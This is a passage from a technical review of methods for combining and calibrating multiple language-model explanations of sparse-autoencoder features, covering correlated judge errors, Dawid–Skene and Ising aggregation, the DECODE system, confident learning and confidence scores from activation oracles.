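Evidence suggests that using language models from different companies reduces shared mistakes less than one might hope. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions from the Helm leaderboard. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, whereas random choice among the three wrong options would give 33%. On a second leaderboard with 349 models, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% for random choice.

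On the second leaderboard, two models from the same company agreed on wrong answers 6.6 percentage points more often than other pairs with similar characteristics, and two models with the same architecture did so 7.6 points more often. More accurate models also shared more wrong answers, even after allowing for company and architecture. Replacing weak explainers with stronger ones would therefore reduce mistakes but could make the remaining ones more alike.

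This measure fits open descriptions better than yes-or-no votes. Two explainers that both describe a feature wrongly could give different answers, such as "war" and "sport", or both write "sport". Two wrong yes-or-no votes always match, so the relevant measure for votes is how often both explainers are wrong.

Kim, Garg and colleagues also used one model's answers as the answer key for grading the others. This inflated weaker models' scores, because their wrong answers counted as right whenever the grading model had made the same mistake. The inflation was especially large for models from the same company as the grading model. This is a reason not to score an explainer's descriptions with a related language model.

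Mixing model families had limited benefit in Kohli's panel. Errors had a correlation of about 0.44 within families and 0.39 across them, and each of the three most similar pairs combined judges from different families. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest correlation, at 0.60. Keeping only the best judge from each family left seven judges with 1.93 effective votes. Asking the judges to reason step by step before answering also lowered the number of effective votes, from 2.18 to 1.94.

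Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, explain why lower correlation may bring little benefit. Suppose two models accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and their errors have correlation ρ. The share of false claims that both accept is

p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂))

The first term is how often both explainers would be wrong if their errors were independent, and the second is how much correlation adds. For explainers A and B, the terms are 0.09 and 0.16, so both are wrong on 25% of questions. Without the correlation, both would still be wrong on 9%.

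Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open-weight models from five families on five datasets of true and false claims. They classified each claim in two ways, using the model's text output and using linear probes on its activations. With one type of probe, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both classified as true fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, the correlation fell from 0.42 to 0.35, but the share rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%. This share ranged from 0.5% to 29% across individual pairs, so a model's family is a poor guide to which pairs will rarely make the same mistakes. Probes shared fewer errors than text outputs almost entirely because they were more accurate, and their errors were at least as correlated.

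### Can researchers detect shared errors without labels?

Gorbett and colleagues also propose a check that doesn't assume independence. They pair each claim with its opposite, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72". A model that accepts both must be wrong about one. If two models each accept both claims, they share an error, and researchers can count such cases without knowing which claim is true. The resulting figure is a guaranteed minimum for how often the two models accept the same false claim.

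The check misses consistent errors. If both models wrongly accept "larger" and reject "smaller", their answers look the same as correct ones. On three of the datasets, 8% to 37% of the claims that two models both accepted were typically false, after the researchers corrected for the models' tendency to answer yes. The check could certify only 2% to 11% as false. No method can raise this minimum without assuming something about which claims are true.

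Researchers could apply the check to a feature by asking each explainer, in separate prompts, whether the feature is active on business competition and whether it is inactive on that topic. This would catch explainers that answer yes too readily, but not two explainers that were both given only English examples of the "in the" feature. Both would consistently answer yes when asked whether the feature responds only to English, and no when asked the opposite.

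The study also provides direct evidence that Dawid–Skene underestimates shared error. The team used Dawid–Skene to estimate each model's error rate, then took the lower estimate in each pair as the maximum error the two models could share. On film reviews, the true shared error exceeded this estimated maximum in 51 of 78 pairs of text outputs.

Another approach is to try to detect false claims among those that two models both accept. Gorbett and colleagues trained a classifier on both models' activations. Given one false and one true claim from a familiar dataset, it ranked the false one as more suspicious 82% of the time, but this fell to about 64% on new datasets. A classifier that used only one model's activations did just as well. The useful signal therefore came from each model's own errors, with no separate sign that the models shared them.

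### Putting the dependence into the statistical model

If explainers' votes are dependent, the aggregation model can include that dependence. Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models*, do this with a model that physicists use for magnets whose neighbours tend to line up. With Jⱼ = 1 for a yes vote and 0 for a no, the probability of a set of votes when the correct answer is y is proportional to

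exp(sum over j of hⱼ(y) × Jⱼ + sum over pairs j, k of Wⱼₖ(y) × Jⱼ × Jₖ)

The number hⱼ(y) controls how readily explainer j votes yes when the answer is y. The coupling Wⱼₖ(y) is positive if explainers j and k vote yes together more often than their separate tendencies would predict, and negative if they do so less often. If every coupling is zero, the formula reduces to the independence model.

In a simpler version, the couplings are the same whether the answer is yes or no, so they cancel out when Bayes' rule compares the two answers. This leaves a weighted vote with corrected weights, which can represent explainers A, B and C exactly. One yes from A multiplies the odds of yes by 70/30, or 2.3. A yes from both A and B multiplies them by 65/25, or 2.6, so the second vote adds little. A no from C then divides the odds by 4, which leaves odds of 0.65, or a probability of 39%.

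The fuller version lets the couplings differ between the two answers, so the amount of agreement is itself evidence about the answer. Balasubramanian and colleagues prove this with an extreme case in which every judge votes yes half the time, whatever the answer is. When the answer is yes, the judges tend to vote the same way as each other, whether yes or no. When it is no, their votes are more evenly split. The votes provide no information under the independence model, but a rule that measures how lopsided the vote is becomes almost perfect as the number of judges grows. Something similar might happen with features if explainers give similar explanations when a feature has a clear theme and different ones when it has none.

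The paper's three-annotator example shows how badly the independence assumption can fail. Annotators 1 and 3 usually vote alike, while annotator 2 tends to differ from them. On one item, annotator 1 votes no and the other two vote yes. The true probability of yes is 3.8%, but the independence model gives 96.8%, even though it uses the right error rates for each annotator.

This example is unusual because two of its annotators do worse than chance. Annotator 1 votes yes 92% of the time when the answer is no and 28% of the time when it is yes, and annotator 3 shows a similar pattern. The combination of votes is also rare, occurring in about one item in 400. Across all eight combinations, the best rule is right 86% of the time and the independence model is right 84% of the time. The example proves that a confident reversal is possible, but the A, B and C case better shows how ordinary explainers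 could cause frequent errors.

Balasubramanian and colleagues tested the approach with six language models, which judged whether passages answered a question, whether comments were toxic and whether summaries were correct. The simple majority needs no fitting, and the researchers fitted every other method without labels. The weighted vote below is essentially Dawid–Skene for yes-or-no answers.

| Task | Simple majority | Weighted vote | Same couplings for both answers | Different couplings |
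|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 80% | 82% | 88% | 90% |
| Toxicity | 69% | 72% | 77% | 79% |
| Summaries | 60% | 61% | 64% | 68% |

The fuller model beat the weighted vote by 7 or 8 points on every task, which is hard to reconcile with Kohli's claim that no weighting scheme can recover the information lost to correlation. Kohli tested majority voting, Dawid–Skene, and weights based on accuracy or pairwise error correlations, but no model with couplings that depend on the answer. The claim therefore seems too strong, since patterns of agreement can contain information that a weighted vote ignores. But Balasubramanian and colleagues compared their models only with other ways of voting, so their results don't show whether a panel with couplings would beat its best single judge, a comparison that Kohli's panel usually lost.

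The couplings also require more explainers. By the counting argument in the previous section, the simpler model needs at least five explainers before we can test it against the votes, and the fuller one needs at least six. Both also need many items. The researchers used between 1,000 and 3,000 unlabelled items per task, and an SAE could easily supply that many. Their proofs concern the best possible rule, but don't guarantee that the fitting procedure will find it.

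### Which remedies suit explainers?

None of these experiments measured how often feature explainers make the same mistakes, so the choice of remedy rests partly on analogy. In each experiment, researchers varied only the model and kept the input the same. Using several models to write the explanations takes few resources and should reduce mistakes specific to one model, but the results above suggest that it would not remove most shared errors.

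Varying the evidence seems more promising. One explainer could read examples from web text, another could read code or a multilingual corpus, and others could use the feature's effects on the output. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* gives some indirect support, since a feature's scores depended much more on the draw of passages than on the explainer model. The draw accounted for 59% of the variance in Pythia's simulation scores. However, a new draw changed the test passages as well as those the explainer read, so this figure doesn't show how much new evidence would change the explainers' mistakes. Descriptions in the study also stayed similar in wording even when their scores differed widely, so similar wording is weak evidence that descriptions are good.

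Researchers could also group explainers that share evidence and give each group one vote. If A and B formed a group that abstained whenever they disagreed, it would be right on 65/90, or 72%, of its votes. Combining that with C's 80% gives the correct 39% when the group votes yes and C votes no. On the trigger ballot for the business-and-war feature, grouping would make the three votes for "business competition" count as closer to one, because two came from observational explainers and the third from a self-description explainer that had probably learned from observational descriptions.

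Grouping can leave too few voters to estimate reliability from agreement, as when A, B and C become two voters. Groups can also overlap. An explainer that uses GPT-4o mini to read activating examples shares its evidence with a Gemini explainer that reads the same examples, and its writer model with a GPT-4o mini explainer that reads projected tokens. Balasubramanian and colleagues criticise nested groups for language-model judges on similar grounds, because the judges' training data, architectures and prompts overlap without forming a neat hierarchy. Couplings can represent such overlaps if there are enough explainers to estimate the couplings.

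With an anchor set, researchers don't have to guess the groups. They can count how often each pair of explainers is right together and wrong together, and use those joint frequencies instead of multiplying separate accuracies. This takes more anchors than measuring accuracy. Kohli's estimate of effective votes stabilized only after 200 to 300 items, and those judges were wrong about a third of the time, which made shared errors easy to observe. If two explainers are each 90% accurate and their errors have a correlation of 0.4, both would be wrong on about 2 of 40 anchors. If their errors were independent, the expected number would be 0.4, so the two cases would be hard to tell apart. With 250 anchors, the expected numbers are about 12 and 2.5, which is usually a clear difference.

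The best plan is probably to vary the evidence first, group explainers that have obvious links, and use 200 or more anchors to look for remaining correlations. Couplings would be worth adding only if there were at least five or six explainers and the couplings improved predictions on held-out anchors.

The anchors must not share the explainers' mistakes either. If the trusted procedure for the "in the" feature used the same mostly English passages as the explainers, it would accept "the word 'the'" and count every explainer that gave that answer as right. The people building the anchor set should therefore draw passages from different corpora, use a scorer unrelated to the explainers' language models, and search for inputs that the existing examples leave out.

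## Can aggregation find mislabelled features?

Even an imperfect aggregation method could save reviewers time by flagging features whose descriptions they should check. A feature is mislabelled if its accepted description fails a stated test of what triggers the feature or what the feature does. The method's precision is the share of flagged features that are mislabelled, and its recall is the share of mislabelled features that it flags.

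Precision depends on how common bad descriptions are, which depends on the definition of "bad". In *automating interpretability with agents*, Parkhamchuk and Payne hand-checked the descriptions that Delphi, the current version of Paulo and colleagues' pipeline, gave for 50 Gemma-2-2B features. They rejected 19 (38%), but only two of those were factually wrong. Seven had the wrong scope, seven described the triggers of features that seemed easier to describe by their effects, and three were unclear or too long.

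Suppose a method flags 70% of bad descriptions and 20% of good ones. If 38% of descriptions are bad, about 68% of its flags are correct. If only 4% are bad, about 13% of its flags are correct, so reviewers spend most of their time on good descriptions.

### How DECODE measures agreement

The closest existing system is DECODE, in which Kim and colleagues compare three language models' descriptions of all 16,384 features in one SAE. Each description has detection, fuzzing and embedding scores. The embedding score measures whether the description is closer in meaning to passages that activate the feature than to passages that don't.

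To measure agreement, DECODE groups similar phrases from the descriptions. Every explainer has a total weight of 1, divided equally among its phrases. The formulas are:

group score = (explainers in the group − 1) / (all explainers − 1) × total weight of the group's phrases

consensus = sum of the group scores / number of explainers

Suppose three explainers each write one phrase: "competition between companies", "rivalry among firms" and "football results". The first two form a group with a score of (2 − 1)/(3 − 1) × 2 = 1. The third phrase is alone, so its score is 0. The consensus is therefore 1/3, although two of the three explainers agree. If all three had described business competition, the consensus would be 1.

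Extra detail can lower the consensus. If all three explainers mention business competition and one adds a separate phrase about hostile takeovers, the shared group has a weight of 2.5 and the consensus falls to 0.83. If all three wrote "plural nouns", the consensus would be 1.

### From agreement to diagnosis

DECODE shows the consensus to a human expert, who works through three stages:

1. **Structural soundness.** The expert compares features with similar directions and looks for pairs that divide one concept arbitrarily. One expert found a feature that was active on words beginning with "sta", such as "station" and "Stanford", and another that was active only on "state". The descriptions were accurate, and the problem was visible only when the expert read the two features side by side.
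2. **Explanation adequacy.** The expert reads each remaining feature's activating texts and decides whether the descriptions match them and are specific enough to exclude other texts.
3. **Failure attribution.** If the descriptions fail, the expert decides why.

Each feature ends up in one of five categories.

| Category | Meaning | Source of the problem |
|---|---|---|
| Incoherent splitting | Two features divide one concept without a clear boundary | SAE |
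| Well explained | The descriptions match the activating texts | None |
| Missed syntax | The descriptions omit a surface pattern, such as a shared word ending | Explainers |
| Missed context | The descriptions omit a shared topic, domain or tone | Explainers |
| Noisy activation | The activating texts have no coherent pattern | SAE |

No expert could inspect every feature, so DECODE trains a classifier on the expert's labels and uses it to label the rest. It asks the expert to label typical features first, then features near the classifier's decision boundary. Finally, it suggests features on which the classifier is confident but two other classifiers disagree with it. In the last two stages, the classifier's inputs are 11 numbers that summarise a feature's scores, consensus and activations.

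### What DECODE found

Three interpretability researchers each spent about two hours with the system and assigned 138 to 168 labels by hand. Kim and colleagues then made reference labels for the 233 features to which at least one of the three had given a final category. One of the paper's authors and Claude Opus 4.8 labelled these features separately, without using the three researchers' labels. The author read the model's reasons before deciding the reference labels.

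The table shows how well different labels matched this reference. An F1 score combines precision and recall for one category. Macro-F1 is the average F1 score over all five categories, and a perfect match scores 1.

| Source of labels | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|
| Score thresholds only | 0.36 |
| One expert and a classifier | 0.37 to 0.41 |
| Two experts and their classifiers | 0.50 to 0.54 |
| Three experts | 0.62 |
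| One expert's hand labels only | 0.60 to 0.65 |
| One expert's classifier labels only | 0.23 to 0.29 |

The first two rows have similar totals but very different errors. Score thresholds found 84% of the well-explained features but only 10% of the noisy ones, and they classified 58% of the noisy ones as well explained. Individual experts found 55% to 75% of the well-explained features and 67% to 87% of the noisy ones. Anyone who relied on the thresholds would have accepted descriptions of many features that had no coherent pattern. A stricter threshold might have done better, since the default accepted an average score of 0.35, below the 0.5 expected from guessing.

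Another reason to be cautious about high scores is that a scorer can sometimes earn them without using the description. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, studied the marked tokens in Neuronpedia's stored fuzzing tests. On GPT-2 small, inactive passages had an average of 3.6 marked tokens and active ones had 1.9. A rule that used only the number of marks reached a balanced accuracy of 0.969, compared with 0.838 for the language-model scorers. That rule was given the number of marks in the inactive passages in advance. A version without this information scored 0.902 on 500 other features, where the language models scored 0.844.

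Chen found no sign that the language models themselves were counting marks, and did not test DECODE's passages. But a high fuzzing score is weak evidence for a description if a rule that doesn't use the description can score higher.

Most of the improvement behind the group's score of 0.62 came from having more hand labels, not from combining experts' opinions. Only 33 of the 233 features had hand labels from more than one expert. Replacing classifier labels with hand labels changed 259 labels across the three sessions, for a net gain of 158 correct ones, while majority voting changed 21, for a net gain of nine. Each expert's hand labels also scored about as well on their own as the group did, although they covered different subsets of the features. The study therefore provides good evidence for careful inspection but little evidence about voting.

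The classifier's poor results also make DECODE's estimates for the whole SAE uncertain. In the three sessions, 43% to 46% of features were labelled noisy, which suggests that the SAE causes more failures than the explainers do, but classifiers assigned nearly all of those labels. The number of features labelled as having missed syntax varied from 70 to 1,187 across sessions. The classifiers may have done better on features outside the reference set, which was unusually hard because DECODE deliberately asked the experts about ambiguous cases.

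DECODE's main limitation for combining explainers is that all three of its explainers were observational. Kim and colleagues also didn't test consensus alone as a way to flag features, so its precision and recall are unknown. The reference labels depend on one author's judgment, with help from a language model. Only 27 of the 233 features fell into the "missed syntax" or "missed context" categories, which together determine two-fifths of the macro-F1.

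Showing experts the consensus can also bias them. One expert read the grouped phrases before the activating texts. For one feature, the main phrase was "missing", and the expert searched the texts for that idea, found few matches and rejected the descriptions. The expert then noticed paraphrases such as "citation omitted" and accepted them. This expert reversed three decisions in this way, while the two who read the texts first showed no such effect. Reviewers who build an anchor set should therefore see the evidence before any explainer's vote.

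### Three causes of a flag

A flag can mean that the description is bad, the feature is incoherent, or the feature is ambiguous, with several defensible descriptions. *FADE* gives an example of a bad description, where a feature responds to the expression "under someone's belt" but is described only as "belt". Texts written from that description don't activate the feature strongly, so clarity is low. But purity is high, because the strongest activations involve belts in some form.

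Low purity is harder to interpret because it can have different causes. One of *FADE*'s low-purity features responds to "each" and to many unrelated words, so it may have no overall theme. Another has several meanings, and its description correctly names only the main one. Neither purity nor DECODE separates these cases, and Kim and colleagues suggest that features with several meanings may need their own category.

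Researchers could try to distinguish the causes by collecting new descriptions from fresh passages and testing all of them on held-out text. Nobody seems to have tested this procedure, but its likely results are as follows.

| Cause | Likely result | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Bad description | Another description passes where the accepted one fails | Replace the description |
| Incoherent feature | The descriptions keep changing and none passes | Record that the feature has no clear theme |
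| Ambiguous feature | Several descriptions pass, each for part of the feature's behaviour | Keep them all, and separate triggers from effects |

Liu and colleagues found that descriptions of a feature's triggers often differ in meaning from descriptions of its effects. If both are candidates for the same label, ambiguity is likely to be common, and flagging every such difference would overwhelm reviewers with correct descriptions.

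Disagreement can also come from a weak explainer. Meng and colleagues tested self-description explainers against Neuronpedia descriptions that had passed a strict quality filter. With 24,000 training descriptions for each layer, their explainers for a 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model agreed with 50.6% of these descriptions at layer 16 but only 24.5% at layer 53. If reviewers had to check every disagreement, they would check about three-quarters of the features at layer 53, even though the filter had already removed many bad descriptions. Estimating reliability separately for each layer would give the explainer less weight at layer 53. However, Meng and colleagues note that agreement with these references does not establish that a description is correct.

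### Descriptions that are unanimous and wrong

Disagreement cannot reveal a mistake that every explainer makes. Parkhamchuk and Payne found a feature that seemed to predict words related to applications. A human expert's description of this effect got a detection score of 55%, while Delphi's description, which covered patterns in the input instead, scored 85.5%.

Parkhamchuk and Payne had also built an agent that could amplify features and read the tokens they promote. It rarely used these tools, because describing effects didn't improve its scores. They estimate that about 15% of the features they examined are mainly about outputs, and report that all the automated methods described these wrongly. Some of those descriptions may have been accurate about what triggers the features. But they would have misled anyone who wanted to know what the features do, and neither disagreement between the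 methods nor a low score would have revealed the problem.

Suppose 100 of 1,000 features are mislabelled, and all the explainers accept the wrong description for 40 of them. A method that flags only disagreements can find at most 60 of the 100, and reviewers who started with Dawid–Skene's least certain answers would probably reach the other 40 last.

The remedy is to reserve part of the review for randomly chosen features with unanimous votes. A small sample can still miss a serious problem. If reviewers check 60 such features and find no mistakes, the true error rate could be as high as about 5%, at 95% confidence. In a catalogue with 10,000 unanimous descriptions, a 5% error rate would mean 500 wrong ones.

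### Ranking suspects with confident learning

Another way to choose features for review is confident learning, which Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang (2019), in *Confident Learning*, developed to find wrong labels in datasets. It needs only one label per item and a classifier that predicts the labels. The steps are:

1. Train the classifier on part of the data and use it to predict the labels of the rest, rotating the parts until every item has a prediction from a classifier that did not train on it.
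2. For each category j, calculate a threshold tⱼ, which is the average probability of j among items with the label j.
3. Find the categories whose probability for an item is at least their threshold. If there are several, choose the one with the highest probability.
4. Flag the item if the chosen category differs from its label.

Reviewers can then start with the items that have the lowest margin:

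margin = P(given label) − highest P(any other label)

Suppose a catalogue sorts features by topic and labels one "sport", but the classifier gives that feature a 15% probability of sport and a 70% probability of business. If the threshold for business is 65%, confident learning flags the feature, with a margin of −0.55. Another "sport" feature has probabilities of 45% for sport and 50% for business. Confident learning does not flag this one, because 50% is below the threshold, although choosing the most likely topic would. The thresholds allow for a classifier that tends to be more confident about some topics than others.

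The same counts can be used to estimate how many labels are wrong. Suppose that of 1,000 features labelled "sport", 600 clearly belong to sport, 60 clearly belong to business, and the other 340 pass no threshold. Confident learning assumes that those 340 divide in the same proportions, so it estimates that about 91 of the 1,000 concern business.

Northcutt and colleagues applied the method to ImageNet, a large set of labelled pictures, and estimated that 645 pictures of missiles had the label "projectile". A missile is a projectile, so that label is too broad rather than false. The method would also flag feature descriptions that are too broad, and reviewers would have to decide whether "comparisons between things" is an acceptable label for a feature about business competition.

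Confident learning assumes that the chance of a mistake depends only on an item's true category. This is unlikely for features, because some have much more misleading examples than others. A classifier trained on the explainers' labels can also learn their systematic mistakes, and would then confirm them instead of flagging them. In experiments with CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures, *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) found that the errors flagged by confident learning did not match those that people recognised.

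Researchers could adapt the method by replacing the classifier with the combined vote of every explainer except the one that wrote the accepted description. But in a catalogue that contains only accepted descriptions, every label is effectively "yes", so they couldn't calculate a second threshold for "no" items. They would need to add rejected descriptions or sort the features into topics. Either way, the ranking seems better suited to deciding what to review than to correcting labels automatically.

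### The missing experiment

Searches of arXiv and the wider web up to early December 2026 found no published study that fitted a crowdsourcing model to observational, intervention and self-description explainers together. The nearest work covers parts of the problem. Oikarinen and colleagues used Bayes' rule to combine human ratings of neuron descriptions. Liu and colleagues combined evidence about features' triggers and effects, but did not estimate how reliable each explainer was. *SAEExplainer* (2026) used tests of both inputs and outputs to compare a tuned self-description explainer with activation oracles and Neuronpedia's descriptions, but did not combine them.

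A direct test needs features whose meanings are known in advance. *FIND* (2023) creates something similar by instructing a language model to act like a neuron that responds to a chosen concept. However, explainers can observe only the simulated neuron's inputs and outputs, so a self-description explainer would have no direction to read. *InterpBench* (2024) is a more useful precedent because it trains transformers to implement known algorithms while keeping their weights and activations similar to those of ordinary models. Researchers could similarly tune a language model so that one direction is active on text about business competition and makes words about war more likely. The self-description explainer would probably have to be a copy of the tuned model, since the original would not have learned what the direction means.

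The planted features should include noisy ones. *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) simulates a neuron whose concept is present in 0.2% of inputs. Its activation averages 1 with a standard deviation of 0.2 when the concept is present, and 0 with a standard deviation of 0.5 when it is absent. Only about 4% of the inputs that push the activation above 1 contain the concept, because inputs without it are so much more common. Reducing the standard deviation of 0.5 to 0.2 raises this share above 99.9%. Researchers could therefore vary this standard deviation to produce anything from a clear feature to one that would mislead almost any observational explainer.

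The votes should come from real explainers, because simulated votes could fit Dawid–Skene's assumptions better than real ones do. *LLM GerryMandering* (2026), which tests methods for auditing language models, similarly plants known effects in data built from models' real answers. It also includes data with nothing planted, where every flag is a false alarm.

The experiment could then proceed as follows:

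1. Plant 1,000 features. Some should have one clear meaning, some should have several, some should have different triggers and effects, and some should have no theme. For others, the example texts should omit an important trigger.
2. Give each feature an accepted description, but make 200 of the descriptions wrong. They could be unrelated, too broad or too narrow, or present an effect as a trigger. Some should be mistakes that the explainers made themselves, because randomly swapped descriptions would be too easy to detect. Keep a second set with no wrong descriptions.
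3. Have at least five explainers from the three families vote separately on triggers and effects.
4. Let each method flag the same number of features, such as 100, and calculate precision and recall.

The main comparison would be between Dawid–Skene, a majority vote and the best single explainer. Researchers should choose the best explainer on separate features, or it could win partly by luck. They should also test DECODE's consensus formula, confident learning, detection or fuzzing scores alone, and a model that allows for shared errors. If a method flagged more descriptions and found 60% of the 200 wrong ones, the margin of error on its recall would be about 7 percentage points, so small differences between methods could be due to chance.

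The researchers should report recall separately for wrong descriptions that every explainer accepts, because a method could miss all of them and still have good average recall. They should then repeat the comparison on a random sample of natural features with carefully checked descriptions, since planted features may be easier to describe. If Dawid–Skene beat majority voting but not the best single explainer, it would be simpler to use that explainer alone and spend the savings on human review.

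## How can a description carry a trustworthy probability?

Flagging features for review requires only a ranking, so a method can do it well even if all its probabilities are too high. The accuracy of the probabilities matters for descriptions that nobody will review. Aggregation models and individual explainers can both produce a number between 0 and 1, but researchers have to check that number against how often the descriptions are right before they can call it a probability.

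### Three ways to score a probability

Expected calibration error, or ECE, measures the gap between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. Researchers sort descriptions into bins by stated probability, such as 80% to 90%, and calculate

ECE = sum over bins of (bin's share of all descriptions) × |share of the bin that is right − average stated probability in the bin|

The Brier score is the average squared error of the individual probabilities, where the outcome is 1 for a right description and 0 for a wrong one:

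Brier score = average of (stated probability − outcome)²

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures how well the probabilities separate right descriptions from wrong ones. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains it as a bet that a randomly drawn right answer has higher confidence than a randomly drawn wrong one. AUROC is how often the bet wins, with ties counting as half a win, so guessing scores 0.5.

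Suppose 60 of 100 descriptions are right. The table compares three imaginary methods.

| Method | Stated probabilities | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant guess | 60% for all 100 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.50 |
| Informative and calibrated | 90% for 50 (45 are right), 30% for the other 50 (15 are right) | 0 | 0.15 | 0.81 |
| Informative but overconfident | 99% for the first 50, 60% for the others | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.81 |

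The constant guess has a perfect ECE, a weakness of the metric that *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) also points out. AUROC detects the constant guess but not the overconfidence in the last row, because it depends only on the order of the probabilities. The Brier score penalises both faults. It is a proper scoring rule, which means it is lowest when the stated probabilities match the true frequencies (*Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, 2026). But a single Brier score doesn't show which fault a method has, so it makes sense to report all three metrics.

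### When are an aggregation model's probabilities right?

Dawid–Skene already gives each answer a probability. By Bayes' rule, that probability matches how often the answer is right among features with the same votes, but only if the prevalence and confusion matrices are correct and the explainers' errors are independent. Singer, Arab and colleagues (2026) prove in *On the Calibration of Crowdsourcing Aggregators* that a Bayesian aggregator is calibrated when the votes come from the process it assumes. The proof does not cover cases where the assumptions fail, as they did for the two explainers with shared evidence.

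The share of explainers that vote for an answer also isn't the probability that the answer is right. If 1,000 independent explainers are each right 80% of the time, about 800 will vote for the right answer and the majority will almost never be wrong, so treating the 80% vote share as a probability would be underconfident. Singer and colleagues prove that as a crowd grows, its vote shares become calibrated only if its average accuracy approaches 100%.

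They then measured calibration on 39 datasets labelled by people and on a crowd of language models. They also tried to correct the errors with temperature scaling, which raises the odds of each answer to the power 1/T and chooses T using items with known answers. With T = 2, for example, a probability of 99% (odds of 99 to 1) becomes 91% (odds of 9.9 to 1). Another method averages the probabilities from majority voting, Dawid–Skene and the chosen aggregator before rescaling. The table gives ECE in percentage points.

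| Aggregator | People: original / rescaled / averaged and rescaled | Language models: original / rescaled / averaged and rescaled |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 12.0 / 10.6 / 8.5 | 9.2 / 5.9 / 7.3 |
| Dawid–Skene | 13.6 / 5.9 / 7.2 | 17.1 / 12.0 / 7.3 |
| GLAD | 13.7 / 6.1 / 6.3 | 14.1 / 8.9 / 7.8 |

Majority voting was typically underconfident and Dawid–Skene overconfident, so averaging them cancels some of the error. Temperature scaling alone worked better for Dawid–Skene on human labels.

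On one task, people and language models answered the same questions about whether one sentence followed from another. Dawid–Skene had a lower ECE than majority voting with people's answers (6.8 points against 16.9), but a higher one with the models' answers. The paper gives inconsistent figures for the models, 8.9 against 1.5 in the text and 17.1 against 9.2 in the table. Correlated errors are a likely reason for the reversal, though Singer and colleagues did not test this. A single crowd of eleven mostly small models is limited evidence, but it suggests that explainers' Dawid–Skene probabilities will need correcting.

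### How confident is a single explainer?

An explainer could also attach a confidence score to its own description. Torrielli and Schneider-Kamp compared five ways to obtain such a score from activation oracles. They used the secret-word game described earlier because every answer is clearly right or wrong. They tested four oracles, one each for Qwen3-8B, Qwen3.6-27B, Gemma-2-9B and Gemma-3-27B. Each method had 6,000 samples per oracle, from 20 secret words, 100 messages to the tuned model and three ways of asking the oracle for the word.

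The five confidence scores were:

- the probability that the oracle gave to the word it wrote
- the share of 20 sampled answers that named the most common word
- a number from 0 to 100 that the oracle wrote when asked how confident it was
- the probability of "very high" when the oracle had to choose among five confidence labels
- forced choice, which calculates the oracle's probability for each of the 20 possible words and rescales these to add up to 100%

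The table gives ECE first and AUROC second. The sampled answers use the default temperature of 1.0.

| Confidence score | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3.6-27B | Gemma-2-9B | Gemma-3-27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer probability | 0.26 / 0.84 | 0.13 / 0.84 | 0.04 / 0.67 | 0.15 / 0.91 |
| Agreement over 20 samples | 0.06 / 0.83 | 0.15 / 0.85 | 0.18 / 0.72 | 0.13 / 0.89 |
| Written number | 0.58 / 0.52 | 0.75 / 0.40 | 0.78 / 0.50 | 0.56 / 0.53 |
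| Five labels | 0.43 / 0.81 | 0.07 / 0.78 | 0.18 / 0.64 | 0.09 / 0.81 |
| Forced choice | 0.08 / 0.94 | 0.08 / 0.94 | 0.09 / 0.92 | 0.13 / 0.96 |

The confidence numbers that the oracles wrote were useless. The Gemma-2-9B oracle wrote "100" almost every time, and the Qwen3.6-27B oracle wrote higher numbers on average when it was wrong. Asking the same question with the five labels gave a useful signal. The most likely label was nearly always "very high", but its exact probability was usually higher when the answer was right.

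Forced choice separated right from wrong answers best on every oracle, and the most confident half of its answers were right at least 90% of the time. It also raised accuracy from 22–43% to 53–65%. Nearly all the wrong free-text answers named none of the 20 candidates, and were often generic words such as "secret" or "password". When Torrielli and Schneider-Kamp applied forced choice to those samples, it picked the right word in 32–48% of them. The oracles therefore had information about the word that did not appear in their written answers.

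Without a list of candidates, agreement over 20 samples was the most dependable score. Other scores had a lower ECE on some oracles, but agreement had the lowest worst-case ECE. Its calibration depends on the sampling temperature, since a higher temperature makes the answers more varied and lowers their agreement. The researchers chose the temperature at which average agreement matched accuracy on a few labelled words. For example, if an oracle was right 20% of the time but its samples agreed 40% of the time, they would raise the temperature. Five labelled words were enough to get close to the best result. On Qwen3-8B, however, the default temperature was already the best, and tuning on five words raised the average ECE from 0.057 to 0.075.

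### What repeated sampling cannot reveal

The 20 samples come from one explainer with one set of evidence, so their agreement estimates how likely the explainer is to repeat an answer. More samples make that estimate more precise, but they don't make it a better estimate of whether the answer is correct. An observational explainer that reads mostly English examples of the "in the" feature might write "the word 'the'" 20 times out of 20.

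Agreement is useful when wrong answers vary more than right ones. In a secret-word test in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, an oracle was right 46.6% of the time. When at least eight of ten samples agreed, it was right 94.3% of the time, but this happened on only 19.4% of the items.

On other tasks, models repeat their mistakes when they answer the same question many times. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analysed 265,000 answers from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 family that 53 participants collected, each drawing 50 per question. On hard multiple-choice science questions, at least 80% of GPT-4.1's answers agreed in 77% of cases, and the majority answer was wrong in 48% of those cases. Greater consistency did not indicate greater accuracy, since the smaller GPT-4.1 mini had similar overall accuracy but reached that level of agreement in only 62% of cases. When it did, the majority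 answer was wrong 36% of the time.

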